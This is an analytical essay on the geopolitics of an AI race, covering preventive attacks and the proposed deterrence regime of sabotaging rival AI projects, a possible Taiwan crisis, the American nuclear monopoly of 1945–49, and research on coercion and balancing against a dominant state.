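Many of the states that considered an attack decided against it. American officials discussed striking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered doing so in 1969, when China already had a few bombs. Neither country went ahead. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the worked example's terms, the attackers chose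 cases where war would bring them small losses, which would not be true of an attack on America or China.

The raids also had mixed results. Iraq lost its reactor in 1981 but then expanded a secret weapons programme that did not depend on it. An AI programme would be easier to continue in secret in some ways, because a copy of a model fits on a few hard drives, but harder in others, because the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city.

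### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the fear of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every state expects this, none makes the attempt.

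Any major power that would otherwise fall far behind threatens the leading state's AI project. It would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons why a rival would carry out the threat. If the builder keeps control of a superintelligence, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the AI may endanger everyone. They think MAIM already describes the leading powers' position, because they consider AI projects relatively easy to sabotage. They combine MAIM with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen each state's own economy and armed forces.

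This is close to the peaceful outcome in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a visible threat of attack persuades a state not to arm. It therefore has the same requirements, which are that the laggard can see the project, know when to act, and do enough damage without losing too much itself.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts all of these. His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* builds on an earlier critique he wrote with Karl Mueller and another colleague.

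A laggard would first have to detect its rival's progress. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about this would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. A spy might learn how many chips a company has bought without learning that its researchers have found a much better way to use them. IAPS is more optimistic, expecting that China would probably notice and be able to respond if the rise to superintelligence took months or years, although a sudden breakthrough could catch it unawares. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose inspections, partly by AI, that could check a project without exposing its secrets. These might work between states that wanted to reassure each other, but a state seeking dominance would have good reason to refuse them.

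The laggard also needs to know when to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most worried about the point at which AI research becomes fully automated, but companies may approach that point gradually. AI might do 30 per cent of the research at a laboratory one year and 60 per cent the next, while people still chose the projects. A laggard that waited for full automation could be too late, but if it attacked at 60 per cent, it might start a war over a project that was about to stall. Mazarr adds that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block the attack. The leader might therefore speed up to get past the danger, although the threat of attack is supposed to slow it down.

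The damage that sabotage would do is also uncertain. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if an attack succeeded, its effects might not last, because countries are building data centres so quickly. If a state has 100 units of computing power and will install another 100 over the next year, an attack that destroys 90 leaves it with 10, but a year later it has 110. The attacker would have to keep bombing, or destroy the chip factories as well. The victim could also move surviving chips from ordinary businesses to its leading laboratory, and its engineers would still understand the research they had done.

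Delay may be enough for some purposes. A laggard that gained a year could use it to disperse its missiles or improve its own models. But the laggard would have to repeat the attack whenever the project recovered, and the holder would be much better prepared after the first one.

The last problem is escalation. Mazarr points out that stability during the Cold War rested on each side's secure second strike. MAIM instead makes attack the normal response to a rival's progress. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and a mistaken report could start a war.

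Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that states should keep the early steps small and agree on what they mean. States would make clear in advance which projects they consider dangerous and how they would respond. They would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill thousands of people. These measures would help if both sides wanted to limit the fighting. But a government whose data centres were burning might be unable to tell a limited attack from the start of a larger war, especially if its military networks had failed at the same time.

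The two sides disagree partly because they picture different kinds of progress. MAIM is designed for a sudden leap that could give one state a monopoly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack, and threats of war would bring the dangers of MAIM without much benefit. His alternative depends mainly on resilience, meaning that states harden and disperse their AI systems so that no attack would be worth making. States would also promise not to attack each other's programmes. But if progress came in a sudden leap, this approach could leave a laggard with too little time to react.

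MAIM is most convincing as an account of covert sabotage. States already spy on one another and break into one another's networks, and will probably do so more as AI becomes more important. MAIM is much less convincing as a way of stopping a determined great power for decades, because each attack would cause only a limited delay and might lead to war.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They look at the politics, taking rapid progress towards AGI as given. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, quotes four variables from the RAND version of their work:

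1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect.
2. How effective the different ways of preventing it would be.
3. What those ways would cost.
4. Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

Most of these appear in the worked example. The expected shift is the fall in q, and the cost of a preventive strategy is the cost of the war. Effectiveness determines whether a successful attack would win the prize or only postpone the problem. If the laggard believes conflict is coming anyway, waiting is less attractive because it would have to fight later at worse odds. The risk is greatest when leaders expect AGI to rapidly bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect the first state's lead to last.

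*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses these same beliefs to argue against racing. If the United States races because it believes that superintelligence will give it a decisive military advantage, it should expect China to believe the same. China would then have strong reasons to stop the project by force, and the United States might never win the race. The objection is sound, because supporters of racing cannot consistently expect a decisive advantage and also assume that the loser will accept defeat quietly.

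Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate because it depends on rivals being convinced that the advantage will be decisive, and many leaders are not. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it exists only in theory. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. For now, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

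The risk of such an attack is low now, but it could rise quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could plainly see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. The risk is therefore low partly because doubt about the technology is widespread, and each impressive new model could weaken that doubt. Companies that advertise their systems as a route to world leadership may also be weakening it.

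Officials and experts who have rehearsed such a moment have wanted information first. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had begun a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached it already. The participants concentrated on how the government could understand what was happening in AI at home and abroad. This is mildly reassuring, but they were playing the Americans, who were not clearly behind, and none of them faced a real threat of ruin.

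The holder might also start the war. Burdette and Demelash judge an attack relatively more likely when it aims to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it aims to prevent one, and *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* repeats this finding. This makes sense because, once AGI exists, nobody can dismiss it as fiction, and its owner may expect to win with few losses. An article in Lawfare suggests that a country with AGI might launch a war of conquest before its rivals could acquire it, though their nuclear weapons could still deter it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 and did not attack the Soviet bomb programme, so a state with a monopoly will not necessarily attack to keep it.

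Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory and reaches a more pessimistic result. The economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in a game played once, each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage each other, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the chance to strike first, and each makes the competition worse.

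Repeated play does not help, which is surprising because players who will meet again can usually punish a cheat later. This may be because a decisive breakthrough would end the game, leaving the loser no later round to retaliate in. In Root's final version, both countries also face growing dangers from misuse, from AI that escapes control and from the spread of AI to others. These shared dangers could make it worthwhile for them to cooperate against proliferation.

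Root's results show that good intentions would not be enough to prevent sabotage if the rewards were as he assumes. They do not show how likely war is. A laggard that would gain from unpunished sabotage may still do better to wait if sabotage could lead to nuclear retaliation. In the worked example, the laggard attacks when the loss from war is 1 but waits when it is 4.5.

### Why deterrence would also have to fail

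Even a laggard with a strong motive to attack may decide against it, so Mueller counts the failure of deterrence as a separate condition for war. According to the editors of Kreps and colleagues, he distinguishes three approaches to averting an attack. The leading state can make an attack likely to fail by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities, it can threaten to retaliate, or it can make peace more attractive, perhaps by sharing technology or opening its projects to outsiders.

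These approaches can interfere with one another. A data centre inside a mountain is hard to bomb, but rivals may wonder why the holder needed to put it there. Hiding the holder's best laboratory protects the researchers but makes it harder for anyone to confirm that they are not about to produce a decisive weapon. Opening the laboratory to inspectors makes this easier to confirm, but the inspectors might learn how to sabotage it.

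Retaliation works best against a large and obvious attack. Everyone would know who had fired a hundred missiles at American data centres. But if a training run failed or a leading researcher died in a car crash, the American government might never be sure that a foreign state was responsible. Mueller warns that such attacks undermine deterrence by punishment. A laggard is therefore more likely to try sabotage that the holder cannot prove than to start an open war.

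Such a campaign could escalate into war. Each side might keep increasing its attacks because the last one had brought no response, until an attack caused a disaster the victim could not ignore. A state could also blame the wrong country for an attack, or mistake an ordinary accident for sabotage.

Physical attacks on data centres have already happened, though not between great powers. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Those buildings were American property but stood in countries without nuclear weapons. A strike on a similar site in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be far riskier for the attacker.

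### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most plausible place for a war over AI to begin, because the United States and China could already go to war over it. Beijing claims the island, and Washington has long supported its defence. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, including most of those that American AI companies depend on. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for AI would add to the tension and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

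If China were the laggard, it could slow American AI by blockading or invading Taiwan, without attacking the American homeland. Chinese leaders might expect a weaker response to this than to a strike on Virginia. They would also have a reason to act unrelated to AI, and could present the operation as settling an old claim. Washington might not know whether China was waging a limited fight over the island or trying to cripple America's most important technology.

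Chinese leaders might also prefer to fight for Taiwan soon if they expected American AI to make the island's defence much stronger in a few years. The prospect of an ordinary military advantage in one region would be enough, even if they didn't believe in superintelligence or world domination. Since the fighting might stay below the nuclear level, they could see it as less harmful to China than a direct attack on the United States. The worked example suggests that this combination of limited harm and falling odds of victory makes an attack more likely.

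But an attack on Taiwan has serious drawbacks as a way of stopping American AI. Destroying the chip factories would reduce the supply of new chips but not affect those already running in American data centres. It would do the most harm to American AI early in the race, when few leaders would think so drastic a step necessary. By the time AI looked decisive, the United States might already have the chips it needed. China would suffer too, because it also obtains advanced chips that depend on Taiwanese production. And the shortage might lead Washington to put its remaining computing power under a single project, which could concentrate American efforts on the very systems China feared.

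If China were ahead, the United States would have to decide how much to risk for the Taiwanese chips its AI companies needed to catch up. It might defend Taiwan more firmly, or destroy the island's chip factories to keep China from taking them. In either case, the AI race would have raised the stakes of a territorial dispute, even if neither government had decided on a preventive war against the other's AI.

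## Does overwhelming superiority let a state get its way?

If no rival attacks before the leading state completes its lead, that state must decide what to demand of other states. Each time one refused, it would have to back down or fight. If the lead made it demand more without making its rivals more likely to comply, it would face more crises than before.

Much depends on the kind of demand. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) separate deterrence, which discourages a state from acting, from compellence, which makes it do something or stop something it is already doing. They consider compellence much harder. A deterred state only has to refrain from acting, and can claim it never meant to act, while a compelled state has to give something up in public. And few governments will believe that anyone would start a nuclear war over a province or a trade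 dispute.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a decisive AI lead is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy, while its main rival, the Soviet Union, had just lost about 27 million people in the war.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later, about 50 in mid-1948 and roughly 170 in mid-1949. Technicians stored the early bombs in pieces, and a team of 39 needed about two days to assemble one. In 1948 only some 30 bombers could carry them, all in a single group in New Mexico. A committee of American officers reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee estimated that Soviet industry would lose perhaps a third of its output, but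 that the Soviet army could still advance across Western Europe.

The United States tried to turn the monopoly into a permanent settlement. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with an immediate ban, the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and controls afterwards.

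Each side wanted the other to take the risk first. If the American plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a secret programme, while the Americans would still have had their stockpile. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, calls the offer generous in the circumstances but says it could never convince Moscow, which saw it as a way to obstruct the Soviet programme while leaving the Americans an escape route. Even if both sides had complied fully, the United States would have been the only country that had built a bomb and knew how to build another. The negotiations had failed by the end of 1946.

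David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a history of the Soviet programme, argues that probably no American plan could have kept Stalin from wanting his own bomb. Stalin had put the programme under his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, two weeks after Hiroshima. It eventually employed several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners, in a country that suffered a famine in 1946 and 1947. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Moscow. Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American forecasts.

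The American nuclear monopoly did not make Soviet diplomats more accommodating either. James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would strengthen his bargaining position. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing, and the meeting ended without agreement. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Poland, Hungary and Romania, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin, where a few thousand Western troops were stationed deep inside the Soviet zone.

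Holloway thinks Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb for intimidation, not for an early war, and decided that the worst response would be to look frightened. On this account, American superiority made Stalin less willing to compromise and sped up the Soviet weapons programme. It also gave him a reason to keep a large army in the middle of Europe, because the ability to overrun America's friends was the nearest thing he had to a nuclear deterrent.

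### What the monopoly may have achieved

According to the same book, the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force. In August 1945 he cancelled a landing on Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands, after President Truman refused him an occupation zone there. In 1946 he withdrew his army from northern Iran and dropped his demand for a share in the defence of the Turkish Straits. During the Berlin blockade, aircraft supplied the city for almost a year, and Soviet forces did not shoot them down, although they could easily have done so. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

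The bomb's influence on each of these decisions is uncertain. American diplomatic pressure and Soviet hopes of winning an oil concession could also explain the withdrawal from Iran. Stalin's country was in ruins, so he would have had reason to avoid war with the United States even if it had never built a bomb. Truman sent about 60 bombers to Britain in July 1948, during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic weapons, and Stalin's spies may have told him how few such weapons the United States had.

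The monopoly may have had its largest effect on America's allies. Western European governments that feared the Red Army could accept a small American garrison and sign the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949 partly because the bomb backed America's promise to defend them. The monopoly thus probably helped Washington protect what it already had (deterrence) while doing little to force the Soviet Union to loosen its hold on Eastern Europe (compellence).

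Many American officials nevertheless believed that sending bombers during the Berlin crisis had worked and would work again. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly 300 bombs and over 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs. Truman again moved bombers to Britain, and later to Guam. China still entered the war that autumn and drove the American army out of North Korea.

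### The war that America did not start

The most extreme way to exploit the monopoly would have been a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Winston Churchill, then out of office, wanted the West to force a settlement while it still had the advantage. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), an article about American strategy between 1949 and 1954, Marc Trachtenberg found that preventive war had more support in Washington than historians had assumed, especially in the air force. Officials who favoured it saw American superiority as an asset that lost value every year.

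Preventive war against the Soviet Union never became American policy. Before 1949 the United States lacked the means to win such a war quickly, and Western Europe would have suffered first. Many officials also found the idea morally repugnant. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war, and Truman rejected it publicly. In September 1950 the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

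Trachtenberg shows, however, that the military balance still affected how bold American leaders were. In the winter of 1950 they avoided widening the Korean War partly because they thought the country was unready for a general war. By 1953, after a huge military build-up, they were much more willing to consider escalating. Superiority can therefore make a state bolder even when it does not change how its rival behaves.

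### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba when the United States had about eight times as many warheads. The gap in intercontinental weapons was even wider, since the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory. If superiority made rivals cautious, the Soviet Union should have been unlikely to take this risk.

American strength probably helped cause the challenge. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had few long-range missiles but plenty of medium-range ones, and he could make up for the shortage by moving some of these closer to the United States. In October 1961 the American government had publicly described how far ahead it was, which exposed his earlier boasts. He also wanted to protect Cuba, which a force of exiles trained by the CIA had invaded that April. Historians still disagree about which motive mattered more.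 But closing the missile gap was a response to America's nuclear lead, and protecting Cuba was a response to its power to invade a neighbour, so on either reading the crisis is evidence against the idea that superiority makes a state safe.

There is more dispute about how far superiority settled the crisis. Preble and Ruiz use recordings of President Kennedy's meetings to argue that it gave him no confidence. On 16 October, as his advisers discussed whether they could destroy the missiles before the Soviets launched them, he asked, "What difference does it make?" He said the Soviet Union could already blow up the United States. He also saw that trading the missiles in Cuba for American Jupiter missiles in Turkey would look fair to most of the world. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned that it would destroy the trust of America's allies. Kennedy sent his brother Robert to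 offer the trade secretly to the Soviet ambassador, and hid it even from his Vice-President, Lyndon Johnson. Preble and Ruiz think the secrecy did lasting damage, because later American leaders drew lessons from the crisis in the false belief that firmness alone had won it.

This evidence comes mostly from the American side, but coercion works on the target, so it matters more that Khrushchev feared American superiority than that Kennedy took no comfort in it. Trachtenberg argued in an earlier article, from 1985, that the balance weighed more heavily on the Soviet side than on the American one. The bargain also favoured the United States. The Soviet Union gave up a major deployment it had just begun, while the United States gave up 15 obsolete missiles it was already thinking of removing and promised not to invade Cuba. A weaker United States might have had to concede more.

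Conventional superiority offers a simpler explanation of the outcome in Cuba. Six of Kennedy's senior officials wrote in 1982 that it had been critical there and that nuclear superiority had not. The American navy could stop Soviet ships in the Caribbean and the army could invade the island, and the Soviet Union could not prevent either without starting a much larger war. Kennedy could therefore take what was in dispute by force, with losses he might have accepted, whereas the United States had no such option in Eastern Europe in 1948.

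The United States got its way in the Cuban missile crisis, but it was in great danger during it. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. A larger American arsenal would not have reduced this danger.

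### Goliath's curse

States that make threats are usually much stronger than their targets, yet the threats often fail. The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled a dataset of 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. The targets met all the demands in only about 41 per cent of cases.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) explains this through reputation. A state that gives in to one demand shows that threats work on it, and may face another. A coercer that sees how much this worries the target can ask for less or offer something in return, and the target will accept. But Sechser argues that military strength makes the coercer more likely to underestimate the target's concern and offer too little.

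Suppose a target would lose 10 by meeting a demand and 25 by fighting a war, but fighting would prevent further demands. The target would accept the demand if it were the last. A target that expects two more of the same size will count on losing 30 by giving in, and so will fight. The coercer could still get its way by offering a side payment of 6, which would reduce that loss to 24.

But the coercer does not know what the target expects. Suppose half of all targets expect one more demand and half expect two. Paying every target 6 secures agreement each time and leaves the coercer with 4 of its 10. If it pays nothing, the targets that expect only one more demand give in and the others fight. A strong coercer that would win the war at a cost of 4 averages 8 by paying nothing, so it does better to fight half the time. A weaker one, for which the war would cost 16, averages only 2 and does better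 to pay. The stronger state therefore fights more wars even if it misjudges no one, and misjudgement of the kind Sechser describes would add to them.

His main case is Finland in 1939. The Soviet Union, with over 40 times Finland's population, demanded land near Leningrad, some islands and a naval base. It offered a larger but much poorer area in exchange, so Stalin saw the need for compensation. The Finns refused, largely because they did not believe the demands would end there. The Soviet army invaded on 30 November and lost more than 120,000 men in three and a half months. Finland then gave up more land than Stalin had first asked for, but it kept its independence.

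The fate of Finland's neighbours suggests that the fear was reasonable. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. These cases also show why success rates can mislead. A historian who stopped counting in December 1939 would have recorded three successful threats and one failure. A state so strong that others yield before it makes a threat will not appear in the data. Suppose that in 100 disputes the weaker side yields without a threat in 70, the stronger side makes a threat in the other 30, and 10 of those threats work. The recorded success rate is 33 per cent, although the stronger side got its way in 80 disputes.

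The coercing state still faces the remaining disputes, and these are the most likely to turn into wars because the targets that have not yielded quietly are the most determined.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a coercer must convince its target both that it will punish defiance and that it will not punish compliance. Greater power makes the threat more believable but the assurance less so, because a state that can easily punish defiance can also punish compliance. They conclude that powerful states need a reputation for restraint. The paper supports this with a survey experiment in which a representative sample of Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. Ordinary citizens may not react as a cabinet would, but the respondents were on the side being coerced, whose reactions the theory is meant to explain.

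### Does the larger nuclear arsenal win?

Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann and, separately, Matthew Kroenig published articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* that reached opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons and coercion. Kroenig then criticised Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings on the blog Duck of Minerva, and Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) replied there in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*.

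Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when the coercer can seize what it wants or can carry out the punishment without much harm to itself. They say nuclear weapons allow neither, because an atomic bomb would ruin the disputed territory and using one would bring worldwide condemnation and perhaps retaliation. Kroenig sees a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, much like the auction Fearon describes. The state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one, and the other side backs down first.

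| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 | 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | The larger arsenal and the smaller one |
| Success | The target meets the demands without heavy fighting | The state achieves its basic goals |
| Result | Nuclear states do no better | Superior states do much better |

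Preble and Ruiz report a finding from Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponent succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts at coercion, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of Kroenig's 2018 book, states with nuclear superiority were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

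The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies address different questions. In most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases the target has no nuclear weapons, so their results are little help in judging whether 5,000 warheads give an advantage over 500. Kroenig's cases cannot show whether nuclear weapons help a state extract concessions from a country that has none, because both sides have them. Nuclear weapons might be useless for extracting concessions from Vietnam even if a larger arsenal gives some advantage in a confrontation with Moscow.

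The findings also depend on how success is defined. Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change, whereas a state in Kroenig's data can win by keeping what it already has. If nuclear weapons deter better than they compel, Kroenig's definition will make them look more effective. The Cuban missile crisis could count as a clear American victory, because the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, or as a compromise, because the United States also removed its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

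Kroenig's sample is also small. Each pair of states enters his data twice, once from each side, so the 52 observations are really 26 pairs, and a crisis with several nuclear participants contributes more than one pair. If the United States and Britain faced the Soviet Union together, that crisis would supply four observations, and a different reading of its outcome could change all of them. In many of the pairs, the superior state was the United States, which had other advantages. Kroenig tries to account for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises, but the small sample limits how well statistics can separate these effects.

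Others attack the reasoning behind his result. Charles Glaser, who opens an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book, says the book does not overcome the long-standing case that superiority matters little once each side can destroy the other. If a president expected to lose 40 cities and his opponent 60, the difference would hardly make war more acceptable to him. Sechser argues, and Preble and Ruiz repeat, that if everyone knows who is superior and superiority decides the outcome, the weaker side should give in at once and there should be no crisis. If nobody knows, superiority cannot be what makes one side back down. This argument refutes only the simplest version of the theory. Leaders may agree about the arsenals and still be unsure how much the other side cares about Berlin or Cuba, so a crisis can still happen and the arsenals can influence it.

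A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, finds that nuclear superiority has often failed to bring the advantages its advocates promise. Preble and Ruiz add that a large advantage may backfire, because weaker states tend to be more determined when their survival is at stake. On balance, superiority may have a modest influence in some crises between nuclear powers, but the evidence does not support a government's expectation that rivals will obey it because its weapons are better.

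### What carries over to AI

This history may not carry over to AI, because nuclear weapons are unusually hard to use. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation for their failure at compellence applies only to weapons that cannot seize the thing in dispute and whose use would have serious consequences for the user. AI might do better on both counts. A nuclear power cannot credibly threaten to destroy a city over fishing grounds, but a state with much better AI might occupy the waters with unmanned boats or shut down the other side's ports for a day. Such an attack would kill few people, and the attacker could repeat or reverse it. AI used below the level of war could therefore be a better tool of coercion than the American nuclear monopoly was, above all against countries that have no nuclear weapons.

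After the Cold War the United States could bomb weak countries at little risk to its own soldiers, yet Cebul and colleagues find that its attempts to coerce states such as Serbia, Iraq and North Korea went badly. Serbia withdrew from Kosovo in 1999 only after 78 days of NATO bombing. A threat that a state can carry out at little risk is easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of how long that state will persist if the target holds out.

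Goliath's curse may be worse for AI than for bombs because digital attacks are so easy to repeat. A country that once let a rival close its ports over fishing would have good reason to expect the same treatment over tariffs or military bases. In the example above, a target gives in if it expects one more demand but fights if it expects two. Targets of digital attacks may expect ten. Many could not fight the holder directly, but they could refuse its demands, cut their networks off from it and look for other protectors.

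Secrecy creates a different obstacle, because a threat that relies on a flaw in the target's software loses much of its force once the holder proves it. The atomic bomb, by contrast, was just as destructive after Hiroshima had shown the world what it could do. If the holder says only that it can switch off a country's power grid, the government there may think it is bluffing, but a demonstration will start engineers looking for the flaw. A large lead would ease the problem, since a holder whose AI had found 50 separate ways in could use one for a demonstration. But that would also set off a search for the other 49, and the holder could not be sure how many would still work a month later.

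Hidden weapons also make assurances harder. Inspectors under the Baruch Plan could have visited mines and reactors, since nobody can make a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium. But nobody could prove that every copy of a model that could attack power grids had been deleted. The order of disarmament, which divided Baruch and Gromyko, would be just as contentious. The lagging state would want to put off its own inspection until the holder had deleted its system, and the holder would want the inspection first. Controls on large computing centres might partly substitute for controls on software.

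Because AI models are easy to copy, the holder could use its lead quickly. In 1946 the United States was still years away from a stockpile that could threaten a large country, whereas a state with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a new model within days, though it would still need to connect them to weapons and plans. Easy copying also threatens the monopoly. After Fuchs gave Moscow a design, the Soviet Union needed four years, reactors and a vast labour force to use it. A thief who took a finished model could use it much sooner. An AI monopoly could therefore become useful sooner than the atomic one and end sooner too, which would leave less time for patient diplomacy and tempt the holder to press its demands while it could.

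Stalin's reaction to the bomb is perhaps the part of this history that applies best to AI, because it depended more on politics than on physics. He assumed that the United States wanted to frighten him, so he conceded less, hurried to build his own bomb and kept an army within reach of America's allies. A state that is behind in AI today could react the same way, refusing small requests to show that it is not afraid. The leading state would then face a more stubborn opponent on every issue, including those on which the two might otherwise have agreed.

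How much other states resisted would depend partly on which state held the lead. China claims Taiwan, most of the South China Sea and land that India controls, so its neighbours could easily imagine further demands after the first. The United States has few territorial claims, but it has overthrown governments far from its borders, so leaders in Tehran or Pyongyang would probably fear losing power more than losing territory. Either holder would find it easier to use its AI to defend an existing border or alliance than to make another state give something up.

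## Do other states combine against an overwhelmingly strong one?

A state that defies a stronger one still has to protect itself, and it can do so by building up its own forces or looking for allies. Both are forms of balancing. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with the balance of power, thought that concentrated power regularly provokes balancing. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), quotes Waltz's view that in international politics "success leads to failure", because a state that gathers too much power drives the others to oppose it.

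Waltz reasoned that without a world government, a weak state has no police to call if a strong one attacks, and because of the commitment problem it cannot rely on the strong one's promises. Weak states therefore tend to side with one another, even when they have little else in common. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz expected other great powers to rise soon and check the United States. If he was right about how states behave, a large AI lead would leave its holder with more and better-armed opponents.

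### Can a lead be too large to oppose?

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *World Out of Balance* (2008), arguing that balancing restrains a leading state only up to a certain point. Beyond it, the other states cannot assemble enough strength to restrain the leader, a state that tries alone risks punishment, and each would rather let another take the risk. Weaker states may then prefer to side with the stronger state, which is called bandwagoning. Schweller argues that many do this for a share of the gains as well as out of fear.

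Suppose the leading state has 100 units of military strength and five others have 30 each. Any four of them together would be stronger than the leader. If each has an 80 per cent chance of joining a coalition, independently of the rest, at least four will join about 74 per cent of the time. If the leader grows to 140 units, all five must join, and the chance of that is about 33 per cent. At 160 units, the leader is stronger than all five combined.

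But a stronger leader also frightens the others more. If the rise to 140 made each of them 95 per cent likely to join, all five would join 77 per cent of the time. Waltz could therefore be right about large leads, and Brooks and Wohlforth about overwhelming ones. In that case the leader is in most danger shortly before opposition becomes hopeless, when the others are badly frightened but could still succeed.

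Distance also affects whether states combine against a strong one. Wohlforth argued in 1999 that any country in Europe or Asia strong enough to rival the United States would alarm its own neighbours first, and they would turn to Washington for help.

### A world with one superpower still has wars

The absence of a rival coalition does not bring peace. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), divides the states below a sole superpower into major powers, which have nuclear weapons and can deter it, and minor powers, which cannot. During the Cold War, a minor power that quarrelled with the United States could ask the Soviet Union for protection. With only one superpower, it has no such protector and must either give way or arm itself, and the superpower may attack before the minor power finishes arming. If the superpower instead withdraws from a region, the states it used to restrain may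 fight each other.

Monteiro counts the United States as at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. Those 22 years made up less than 10 per cent of American history but contained more than 25 per cent of the country's years at war.

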